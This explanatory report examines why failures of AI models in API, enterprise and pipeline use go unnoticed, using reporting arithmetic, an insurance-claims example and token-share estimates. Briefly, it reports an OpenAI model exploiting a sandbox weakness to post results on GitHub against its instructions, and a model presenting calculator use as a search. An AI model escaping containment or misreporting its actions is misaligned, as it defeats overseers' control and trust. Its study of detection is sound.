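# How failures go unnoticed in API, enterprise and embedded uses of AI models

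## Where model outputs go and who reads them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The company that trains it, the developer, usually offers it in several forms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run a public chat product and also sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. They measure API use in tokens, units of text roughly the length of a short word or part of one.

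A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank or a hospital, that uses a model in its own work or service. Some deployers write their own software around the API. Others buy from an integrator, a company that builds a model into software or a device and sells the result. The user of such an embedded product may not know which model it contains, or that it contains one at all. Some deployers also run automated pipelines, in which another program uses a model's output without a person reading it first.

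A failure is an output or action that is wrong or harmful by the standard of the task, whether or not anyone notices. Many software faults trigger an error message, but a wrong answer from a language model usually does not, because it has the same grammar and format as a right one. A silent failure is a failure that triggers no error and looks like normal output. An incident is a failure that someone has recognised as having caused or nearly caused harm. The EU's AI Act defines a narrower category, the serious incident, by a list of harms such as death or serious damage to health, and requires companies to report such incidents.

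### The claim that release finds failures

A common argument for releasing models widely is that millions of users will find the failures fast. OpenAI holds a milder version of this view, called iterative deployment, in which it releases gradually more capable systems, studies how they behave in real use, and applies the lessons to the next one. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post that was new when Fortune (2025) covered it in March 2025, the company wrote that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post tilted the company towards releasing a model unless incontrovertible evidence showed an immediate danger. His objection concerns the burden of proof before a release and doesn't address whether release brings failures to light.

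OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes failures that appeared in use after tests had missed them. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model designed to work unattended for long stretches. In one run, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the environment meant to contain it, and then submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. This is good evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss, but little evidence that having many users helps, since OpenAI credits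 the discovery to the deployment being small and closely monitored.

Crowd scrutiny is the discovery of failures by many independent users who see outputs, recognise errors and share them publicly. The closest evidence on it comes from older systems. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied cases in which ordinary users exposed faults that formal testing had missed. They retell the story of a product team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software, then learned only after launch that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) makes the more general claim that expert-led audits often miss serious problems that everyday users detect quickly. It bases this claim partly on Shen and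 colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

### What a crowd needs

The best-known case in the study by Shen and colleagues began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call between himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's software cropped the colleague out of the preview. The user flipped the image and got the same result. Others then ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When somebody suggested that the software might prefer McConnell's red tie, a tester swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Thousands of users took part, and newspapers reported the story. Twitter said that it had tested the software for bias before using it, and promised to rely less on the cropping model.

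Crowd scrutiny works only when someone sees the output, recognises the error, is free to share it, and reaches someone who can connect it with other reports. All four conditions held in this case.

The last of these is easy to overlook, and two other cases from the same study show its effect. Guests on Booking.com who chose the lowest option for every aspect of a hotel found that the site's algorithm still gave it 2.5 out of 10. Guests could not talk to one another on the site, so each experimented alone and complained in a hotel review. The fault was real but got little publicity, though Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1. Business owners on Yelp suspected the site of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising, and they compared experiences in a discussion forum. The affair grew to almost 700 lawsuits and heavy press coverage, although nobody proved the bias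 and the suits failed.

So connecting reports brings them attention but doesn't show that they are right. The four conditions don't guarantee attention either. In January 2019, a Twitter user had pointed out that the same cropping software cut off two women's heads and kept two men's. Hardly anyone joined in, and Shen and colleagues don't explain the difference in response.

### One error on four paths

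A hypothetical insurer uses a model to process workers' compensation claims. For each claim, the model summarises the medical records and the notes of the adjuster (the employee who investigates and settles the claim) and fills in a set of fields. A scoring program uses the fields to estimate the claim's cost and select claims for investigation. In one file, a doctor has written that the claimant's old back injury healed years before the accident, but the model reports it as a continuing condition. The consequences of this error depend on where the model's statement goes.

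Suppose first that the claimant pastes the doctor's note into a public chat product and asks for a plain-language version. The product shows the mistake to the claimant, who knows better than anyone whether the back had healed and may post a screenshot for strangers to compare with their own. All four conditions can hold. But people may not want to publish their medical records, and a user who asked because the note was hard to follow may believe the answer.

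The same sentence could also appear in a draft on an insurance adjuster's screen. Allianz, for example, launched its Insurance Copilot in 2024 to help adjusters with car claims in Austria. An adjuster with the file open is better placed than most members of the public to spot the error, and may well do so. But the file is confidential, as is much of what goes on inside the company, so the adjuster isn't free to share the error outside it. The adjuster corrects the draft, perhaps tells a supervisor, and goes on to the next claim. The insurer may learn a good deal about its tool from such corrections, but an adjuster at another insurer using the same model won't hear about them.

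In the pipeline itself, the model writes "yes" in a field for pre-existing conditions and the scoring program reads it. Nobody sees the output or has a draft to correct, so the other three conditions never become relevant. Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues built a working prototype of such a system for *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), with funding from the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance statisticians. A model reads medical records, phone transcripts and adjusters' notes, first one document at a time and then for the claim as a whole. The full design has 36 output fields, including the severity of the claim and the risks of litigation and fraud, in a format that other actuarial software can read.

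The prototype did well in the researchers' tests on invented claims. Two clinicians reviewed 14 of the fields and gave average marks of at least 4 out of 5 in every category. Sorting claims by the model's severity ratings cut the error in an estimate of total claim costs from 6.5% to 4.0%. The designers also restricted many fields to a fixed list of values, required cost figures to agree with one another, and made the model give a confidence score and cite the passage behind each entry. These checks catch malformed or contradictory entries, but Lieberthal and colleagues acknowledge that the checks cannot fully prevent "coherent-but-incorrect extractions". The healed back is an example, because "yes" is a permitted value and contradicts nothing else in the record. The cited passage would reveal the mistake only to someone who opened it.

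It is less clear how often insurers accept such fields without anyone reading them. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that 64% of the generative AI uses they reported were back-office tools, including ones that extract data from medical reports. But most of the insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and EIOPA describes their human oversight as strong.

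Some weeks later the claimant gets a letter with a low offer, or a notice that the claim is under investigation. On this path, the last of the four, recognition fails. The claimant may be sure that the decision is unfair, but has never seen the summary and has no reason to suspect a model. The claimant may complain about a mean insurer or a careless adjuster, but no one who collects reports of model failures would know to count that complaint.

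Surveys suggest that this kind of ignorance is common. NatCen, a British social research organisation, found that 93% of UK adults knew of driverless cars, while 24% knew of AI that judges loan eligibility and 18% knew of AI in welfare assessments. These figures measure only whether people have heard of a use, not whether they know it has affected their own case. A Gallup-Telescope poll reported in Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) found that 99% of people in the United States had used a product with AI in it during the previous week, and that nearly two-thirds did not realise it. That poll covered all kinds of AI, including navigation apps, so it is only a rough guide to language models.

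The public sees some of the outputs that pass through an API, so these paths should not be sorted by technology. Travelers, an American insurer, built its claim assistant on OpenAI's models and APIs, and the assistant talks directly with customers who phone to report car damage (Claims Journal, 2026). Duolingo Max, a language-learning app, is also a public product built on another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-4; Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) use it as an example in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. People who use these services see or hear the answers and can post about them. An internal company tool may also have thousands of attentive expert readers.

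### What each party in the chain sees

The insurer in the example may never deal with the developer. It may buy claims software from an integrator, which rents the model from a cloud platform (a company that runs models on its own servers for customers).

| Party | Role in the insurer example | What it normally sees | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | Its own tests and the traffic on its own services | Claim files and summaries that pass through the cloud platform |
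| Cloud platform | Runs the model | Requests and outputs as it processes them, some of which it may keep | Any means of telling whether a summary is true |
| Integrator | Sells the claims software | Its own instructions to the model, its test cases and complaints from customers | Instructions that other parties add, and the outcome of each claim |
| Deployer | The insurer | The claim file, the fields, the score and the decision | Changes to the model, and other insurers' experience with it |
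| Person affected | The claimant | The letter, and the facts of the injury | The summary, the score and often the fact that a model was involved |

One company can hold several of these roles. Stein and colleagues point out that OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT, hosts it and runs the application, so a wrong answer there appears on the developer's own service. When different companies hold the roles, customers expect confidentiality from their suppliers, and information stops at the boundaries between companies. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a page of Amazon's terms for its cloud platform Bedrock, Amazon may keep customers' content and for a few models may review it, but the model's developer does not receive it. Microsoft likewise tells customers of its Foundry platform that their prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. Some customers also obtain zero data retention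 (ZDR), under which the developer does not keep their prompts and outputs after processing them.

Most of the reviews that do take place are abuse monitoring, which checks customer traffic for forbidden uses. An insurer that summarises its own claims breaks no rule, so this monitoring would not flag a wrong entry about a healed back. If the integrator runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on its own machines, neither a cloud platform nor the developer sees any of the traffic.

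A party further down the chain may notice a fault but be unable to trace it. Each company can add its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every request. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that deployers are often unaware of prompts that others have added, so they cannot tell whether a bias comes from their own instructions, someone else's or the combination. The provider can also change the model after a firm has deployed it. An insurer could test its pipeline thoroughly in March and be running a different model in June. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that when a firm buys a model from a provider, the duty of constant monitoring falls on the firm, which neither changes the model nor observes when it changes.

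Warnings can also fail to pass from supplier to user, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons. The supplier may withhold what it knows about a risk, most likely for commercial confidentiality, or may not know that it has created one. Some risks arise only when two companies' components are combined, so there is nothing to pass on until the system is in use.

Hiring software has the same problem. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), employers may be unable to get the applicant data that mandatory audits require. Without it, they cannot determine whether discrimination began in a recruitment platform's filter or in their own tools. The vendors may also have no legal right to use applicant data to develop their models.

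To connect complaints involving different companies, an outsider would need to know which companies use the same model. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, made the largest attempt in this literature to trace such links, using more than 13,000 public documents that mention about 9,700 organisations. They warn that public documents omit private deals and that their coverage is densest around the big model providers, so it could easily miss a contract between a claims-software vendor and a mid-sized insurer. If the same model misread claims at two insurers in the same way, both claimants could complain publicly without anyone having grounds to connect their complaints.

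## The arithmetic of finding failures when few outputs are read

How long a failure goes unreported depends on how many failures there are, and on how many get through each step between the output and a person who can do something about it. A short formula puts these together:

expected reports per day = outputs per day × failure rate × share read × share recognised × share passed on

The failure rate is the fraction of outputs that are wrong. The share read is the fraction of outputs that a person looks at. The share recognised is the fraction of errors in those outputs that the reader notices. The share passed on is the fraction of noticed errors that reach somebody outside the organisation, such as the developer or a journalist.

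Epidemiologists reason the same way when official figures miss some sick people. *The burden of legionnaires’ disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* describes a pyramid in which a case enters the figures only if the patient seeks care, gets the right diagnosis and has a doctor or laboratory report it. At each level, the researchers estimate the probability x of reaching the next one and multiply by 1/x to account for the missing cases. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* notes that infections are especially easy to undercount when they cause no symptoms or clear up by themselves. Silent failures are also easy to undercount, because nothing about them prompts anyone to look.

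The Belgian researchers had national data and earlier studies to use. Comparable figures for model outputs are scarce, so this example uses made-up numbers. A model produces 10 million outputs a day, and 1 in 100,000 is wrong, which makes 100 failures a day. If people read every output, recognise 20% of the failures and report 1% of those, there are 0.2 reports a day, or one every five days on average. If people read only 1% of the outputs and nothing else changes, there are 0.002 reports a day, or one every 500 days.

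If reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, the chance of getting at least one within t days is 1 − exp(−rate × t), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Over 30 days, rate × t is 6 when people read everything, so the chance is about 99.8%. When they read 1% of outputs, rate × t is 0.06 and the chance is about 6%.

| Illustrative example | People read every output | People read 1% of outputs |
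|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | 100 | 100 |
| Expected reports per day | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Average wait for a report | 5 days | 500 days |
| Chance of a report within 30 days | 99.8% | 6% |
| Average number of failures up to the first report | 500 | 50,000 |

The last row is 1 divided by the product of the three shares, so it doesn't depend on the number of outputs. A busier service gets its first report sooner, but after the same number of failures.

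The 1% for the share of recognised errors that users pass on has a rough counterpart in real data. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. Every answer had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the developers rated only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. This isn't the share of recognised errors that they reported, because some ratings may have been praise and many answers were presumably fine. But a language model that read the developers' follow-up messages found a negative tone in about 7% of turns, so even if every rating had been a complaint, there would have been only about one for every dozen negative turns. Clicking a button inside a tool also takes far less effort than reporting an error to another company. Users of public chat may not give feedback much more often.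 *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites work on public chat logs in which only a minority of turns explicitly correct the model.

The share of errors that readers recognise is harder to estimate, and a single number for it can mislead. A figure of 20% might mean that a reader has a one-in-five chance of spotting any given error, or that one error in five is obvious to everybody and nobody can see the rest. In the second case, a large group of readers will report the obvious errors within days but never the others, however large the group is.

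### What a clean record is worth

If a company checks n outputs and finds no failures, then by the statistical rule of three, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the failure rate is p, the chance of getting n good outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−pn) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3, so any rate above 3/n would produce no failures in n outputs less than 5% of the time. The approximation is good for samples larger than about 30, provided the checker picks outputs at random and recognises every failure.

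By this rule, it takes 300,000 checked outputs with no failures to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000. Engineers call that level of reliability "five nines", for 99.999%. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that estimating such low rates with any precision takes a prohibitive number of model runs.

The n in the rule must be the number of outputs somebody checked, not the number produced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* likewise cautions that "zero events detected" doesn't show that a medical treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* uses the example of asking a city's residents about burglary. If 99% answer and none reports a burglary, burglary there is at least rare, but the same result from 10%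 is much weaker evidence.

In the worked example, the model produces 300 million outputs in a month, people read 1% of them, and nobody outside hears of a failure. A failure has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of being read, recognised and passed on, so the month gives an outsider about as much evidence as 6,000 checked outputs. Applying the rule to 6,000 outputs gives a limit of 1 failure in 2,000, which would allow up to 5,000 failures a day. Applying it to all 300 million would lead someone to conclude, wrongly, that fewer than 1 output in 100 million is a failure.

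Using the same numbers, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has this fault and fails 100 times a day. If people read every output, a month without reports should lower that estimate to about 0.25%. If they read 1%, a month without reports is nearly as likely with the fault as without it, so the estimate should fall only to about 48.5%. "No known incidents" is therefore strong evidence against the fault when people read every output and almost no evidence when they read 1%, and the outsider can't tell from the phrase alone which case applies.

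The deployer may know much more than the outsider. An insurer whose staff carefully check 6,000 randomly chosen claims and find no errors can put the same upper limit on the error rate, 1 in 2,000, without guessing how many errors people recognised or reported. But that limit applies only to the insurer's own claims, processed with its own instructions to the model.

### Forecasting failures from small tests

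Developers can try to estimate rare failures before release instead of waiting for reports. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by estimating each test query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model gives a bad answer to that query. Because a model can answer the same query differently each time, a query may have some chance of producing a bad answer even if it doesn't do so in the test. They estimate p by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the model's probability of giving one specific harmful answer.

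They then turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and estimate, for each, the fraction S of queries that score above it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line at the top of the range:

log S = aψ + b

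Here a is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, the researchers set S to 1/n, solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert that score back into a probability. A test with 1,000 queries can so yield a forecast for the worst query in 100,000.

Most of the experiments tested four of Anthropic's models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The researchers also generated 100,000 system prompts that set a model up as an assistant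 in sales, medicine and other fields. They forecast the highest probability with which any of these prompts would lead the model to make a misaligned choice, such as seeking power, on a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results show that a test without failures can still help predict later failures. But the largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, and a company that tests thousands of queries and then serves billions would have to extrapolate much further. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and later queries from the same source, so they did not establish what happens when users start asking for different things.

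Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine what happens when these assumptions fail. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. If the dangerous prompts differ in kind from the rest, the line describes only the ordinary ones. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They propose training the model so that its worst cases follow the line. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

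Another remedy is to test on real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, had new OpenAI models write the next reply, and compared the failure rates with those after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. It was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the live system, which they expect to be able to reduce.

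According to OpenAI, the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so the failure in the worked example would be only just common enough to detect. The sample left out enterprise and API traffic, so the method's accuracy there is unknown. These forecasts also need an automatic way to recognise the failure. Jones and colleagues looked for set answers and keywords. OpenAI used a grading model with instructions for 20 categories, but these were all disallowed content or misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tools, and none covers an honest mistake about a healed back.

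### Checks that cover every output

The calculations so far cover only failures that a person finds by reading the output. They leave out automated checks, which are the main reason to expect businesses to do better than the public at finding failures. A program can check every output. It can reject entries that break the schema (a description of the permitted fields and values), run tests on generated code, and compare a prediction with what later happened.

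Businesses, like the adjuster with the claim file, also know their task, and they do it repeatedly. Someone who asks a chatbot a question may never ask it again, but an insurer processes thousands of similar claims. If the model normally finds a pre-existing condition in 12% of 10,000 claims a month, the insurer expects about 1,200, give or take 65. A fault that added 200 false entries would stand out in that month's count, even if no one had read any of the claims.

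There is some evidence that automatic reading finds more than voluntary reporting does. Nam and colleagues ran a program over Google's logs that detected satisfaction or frustration in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as often as developers used the feedback buttons. Its labels matched human judgement in 75% of a sample. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit would have found calculator hacking before release.

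To include such checks, the formula needs two more terms. Let M be the share of failures that automatic checks catch, and K the share of those catches that the customer passes on. If the customer corrects whatever the checks catch, people can come across only the remaining failures:

expected reports per day = outputs per day × failure rate × [M × K + (1 − M) × share read × share recognised × share passed on]

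Suppose automated checks catch half of the failures in the example where people read 1% of outputs. The customers would then find 50 failures a day, 2.5 times the 20 a day that a crowd would notice if it read everything and recognised 20% of failures. If each group passed on 1% of the failures it found, outsiders would hear of one about every two days from the customers and every five days from the crowd.

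But if the customers pass on nothing, outsiders wait 1,000 days on average, twice as long as without the checks, because fewer failures are left for people to find. Customers with good checks lose nothing, since they have avoided the harm. The longer wait hurts other customers of the same model who lack those checks and receive no warning.

The value of M depends on the kind of error. Schema checks are good at catching missing fields, impossible dates and text where a number belongs, but not the false "yes" about the healed back. Even when a check catches an error, the message may hide the real problem. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) examined nine models and found that when a model wraps its answer in unwanted formatting marks, the error message never includes the underlying schema violation. Automatic checks on generated code, the first of which is the compiler, also miss errors.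 *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025) describes programs for small devices that compile successfully and fail only when they run.

The insurer's baseline can reveal common errors but not rare ones. A fault that affects 1 claim in 100,000 would add one false entry every ten months, too few to show up in a monthly count. A baseline also fails if the fault was there from the start, because the insurer then mistakes the faulty rate for the normal one.

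Comparing outputs with later outcomes can catch an error that looks entirely plausible, but only once the outcome is known. The comparison can also mislead when the output influences the outcome. If the false "yes" leads to a low offer and the claimant accepts it, the claim closes at a low cost and the records seem to confirm the model's assessment.

Some companies may use a second model as the checker. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive users deletes all users instead. When asked to improve the answers without any hint about the errors, a large model fixed 86.3% of them and a small model fixed 42.7%. With simulated user feedback, the large model fixed 95.6% and the small model 77.9%. This is a good result for automatic checking,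 at least with a strong model.

In the same experiment, such checking was weakest on the cases that the large model had fixed only with feedback. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a stronger model to compare the corrected and uncorrected answers in these cases, it preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. On real conversations the figure was 34%, but that number deserves less weight because the automatic test of whether an answer was fixed agreed poorly with human judgement.

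One reason may be that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A model that would have made the same mistake will mark it as correct, so a company can't treat a second model's approval as an independent check.

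Checks can also fail silently. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. The assistant had 4,286 automatic tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. In one failure, an error page got into the assistant's stored data, and the model turned it into a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, yet all the tests passed. Wu also found that 67 checks had been running empty commands for months.

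People looking at the output found about 70% of these silent failures, after 13 hours to 60 days. That figure doesn't measure how well checks work in general, because Wu included only failures that the automatic checks had missed at first. Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the configuration and behaviour checks had prevented none of them. After Wu added checks for the known faults, they could block 87% of the incidents from happening again. If other systems behave like this one, somebody usually has to notice a new kind of failure before a program can look for it.

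### One model behind many customers

A single model's failures are not independent, although the calculations above treat them as if they were. A model that misreads one way of describing a healed injury is likely to misread it at every insurer that uses the model.

Forecasting research gives an idea of how strong this effect can be. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. Ten such agents were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they got 67.6% of the questions right, which was no better than a single agent, at 70.2%.

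Switching to another company's model may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. But forecasting probably exaggerates the effect, because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, however differently they reason. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more broadly that whether models agree "too much" depends on which questions researchers pick and how much agreement they expect from independent models. These correlations therefore shouldn't be used directly in a calculation about insurance claims.

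When many deployments share an error, it does more harm and is more likely to be noticed. Suppose that an update introduces the healed-back error at 100 insurers at once, and that each has a 1% chance in any month of noticing it and telling the developer. With a single insurer, the average wait for a report would be 100 months. With 100 insurers that notice independently, the chance of at least one report in the first month is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But a hundred times as many claimants get a wrong assessment in that month, so the average number wronged before the first report stays about the same.

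Even this assumes that the insurers notice independently. If they all bought the same claims software with the same built-in checks, whatever the checks miss at one insurer they would miss at all the others. The chance of a report could then stay close to 1% a month while the harm grows a hundredfold. It wouldn't help much for an insurer to compare its rate of pre-existing conditions with a competitor's, because both would have risen.

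If a report does get through and includes the input that caused the error, the developer can try to reproduce the error. Because customers share the model, correcting it can protect all of them, including those that never noticed anything wrong.

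## Measurements of how much use lies outside public view

No developer publishes what share of its models' outputs stays out of public view, so outsiders have to work it out from published token counts, user numbers and revenue. Google's figures are the best place to start, because the company has reported its API traffic and the total for all its services on the same occasion.

### Google's token counts

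Sundar Pichai (2025), Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that customers were processing 7 billion tokens a minute through direct use of its API. Google as a whole was then processing over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) put the API rate at roughly 19 billion tokens a minute and the total at over 3.2 quadrillion a month by May 2026.

An average month has about 43,800 minutes, so 19 billion tokens a minute is about 830 trillion a month, or 26% of 3.2 quadrillion. The same calculation for October 2025 gives 24%.

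Google has published the API rate more often than the total. The rate was over 16 billion a minute in April 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*) and about 22 billion in July (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports nearly 32 billion for the third quarter.

| Date of report | API tokens per minute | API tokens per month | Total per month | API tokens ÷ total |
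|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 billion | 307 trillion | over 1,300 trillion | 24% |
| April 2026 | over 16 billion | 700 trillion | | |
| May 2026 | about 19 billion | 832 trillion | over 3,200 trillion | 26% |
| July 2026 | about 22 billion | 964 trillion | | |
| October 2026 | nearly 32 billion | 1,400 trillion | | |

The latest API rate is about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, slightly more than the total Pichai gave for all of Google a year earlier. Calculating the API's share of Google's total would require a total for the same quarter. If the total had stayed at its May level, the API's share would have risen to 44%. But the total grew almost as fast as API traffic between October 2025 and May 2026, so 44% is better treated as an upper limit. If the share had stayed at 26%, Google's total would now be about 5.4 quadrillion tokens a month.

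These figures go out of date quickly. In May 2024, Google as a whole processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month. Two years later, its API alone processed that many in under nine hours.

### What the 26% leaves open

The 26% is an estimate of the share of Google's traffic that comes through its API, which isn't the same as the share the public can't see. The estimate also assumes that Google's total includes API traffic. Pichai describes the total as tokens processed "across our surfaces" and then lists the API figures as part of the same growth, which suggests that it does, but he never says so. If it doesn't, the API tokens have to be added to the total before dividing, and the share falls to 21% for May 2026 and 19% for October 2025.

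Some API traffic also reaches the public, as with Duolingo Max. The jeweller Swarovski, one of the cloud customers Pichai named in October 2025, uses Google's models for its marketing emails. A token count does not separate such emails from text the public doesn't see, such as a field in a claims file.

The other 74% isn't all public either. Much of it presumably comes from Google Search, whose AI Overviews (summaries above the search results) had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, and from the Gemini chat app, which had over 900 million. But Google has also put its models into Gmail and Docs, where often only the writer sees a draft, and into BigQuery, which companies use to analyse their own data. Gemini-powered workflows in BigQuery grew more than thirtyfold in the year to April 2026. Google doesn't say how many tokens these workflows use or whether it counts them as API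 traffic.

Only one hidden part of the traffic has a published figure. In May 2026, Google's own staff were putting more than 3 trillion tokens a day through its AI tools for software developers, up from half a trillion a day in March. That is about 91 trillion a month, or 3% of the total if the total includes it. Adding it to the API traffic would raise the 26% to 29%.

A small number of organisations produce a large part of the API traffic. In the twelve months to April 2026, 330 Google Cloud customers each processed over a trillion tokens, and 35 of them reached 10 trillion, which adds up to at least 350 trillion for those 35. If one of them runs its tokens through a pipeline, only that company's staff and software are in a position to notice errors in trillions of tokens.

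### OpenAI's API and its chat users

OpenAI reports API traffic in tokens and ChatGPT use in weekly users, so the API's share of total use can't be calculated from its published figures. OpenAI (2025) put its API traffic at 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, when ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users. Six months later, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser (2026), reported over 15 billion tokens a minute and 900 million weekly users in *The next phase of enterprise AI*. API traffic had grown to two and a half times its October level, while the number of users had grown by about an eighth. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users in September but no new API rate.

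A rough comparison is still possible. The API's 15 billion tokens a minute amount to 21.6 trillion a day. To match that, ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would have to average 24,000 tokens each a day. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that ChatGPT users spent 17 minutes a day in the app as of November 2025. At 250 words a minute, a person could read about 4,000 words in that time, or perhaps 6,000 tokens.

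So the API probably handles more text than ChatGPT's users read, but it doesn't necessarily handle more tokens than ChatGPT does. ChatGPT also processes text that nobody reads, such as hidden reasoning, web pages it consults and the earlier part of a conversation, which the model reprocesses with each new message. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes that a small fraction of heavy users may account for much of ChatGPT's token use, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much.

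People also use chat products for work that they may not be free to share. In a poll of Americans that Epoch AI ran with Blue Rose Research, 36% of those who had used AI in the previous week had used it to help with their work, but only 18% said that their employer gave them access to a chatbot. Epoch AI concludes that many people use free or personal accounts for work. But another 18% weren't sure whether they had access, and if all of them did, the gap could disappear. Still, when an insurance adjuster pastes a claim file into a personal ChatGPT account, that use is counted in ChatGPT's usage figures even though the file is still confidential.

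The published API rates may also leave out a good deal of business use. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) describe how model developers run their own API services while cloud platforms sell the same models through separate ones. If Dresser's phrase "our APIs" means only the services OpenAI runs itself, the 15 billion figure excludes calls to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Google's API figure covers only its own models, so it excludes the Claude models that Google sells on behalf of Anthropic.

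### Why revenue is a poor guide

For Anthropic, the most prominent figures are about revenue. In October 2026, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell its models. Before the filing, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the enterprise share of revenue at roughly 80%. Dresser put OpenAI's share at more than 40% in April and expected its business revenue to equal its consumer revenue by the end of 2026.

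Enterprise revenue includes both API use and accounts that companies buy for their staff, who read the answers on a screen. Enterprise's share of revenue therefore doesn't show that four-fifths of what Claude writes goes to businesses and stays there.

Most users of public chat products don't pay for a subscription. ChatGPT had 35 million paying consumers in July 2025, according to Epoch AI, and nearly 800 million weekly users in August. Subscription revenue therefore doesn't reflect the outputs of more than nine in ten users, so the business share of revenue probably overstates the business share of outputs.

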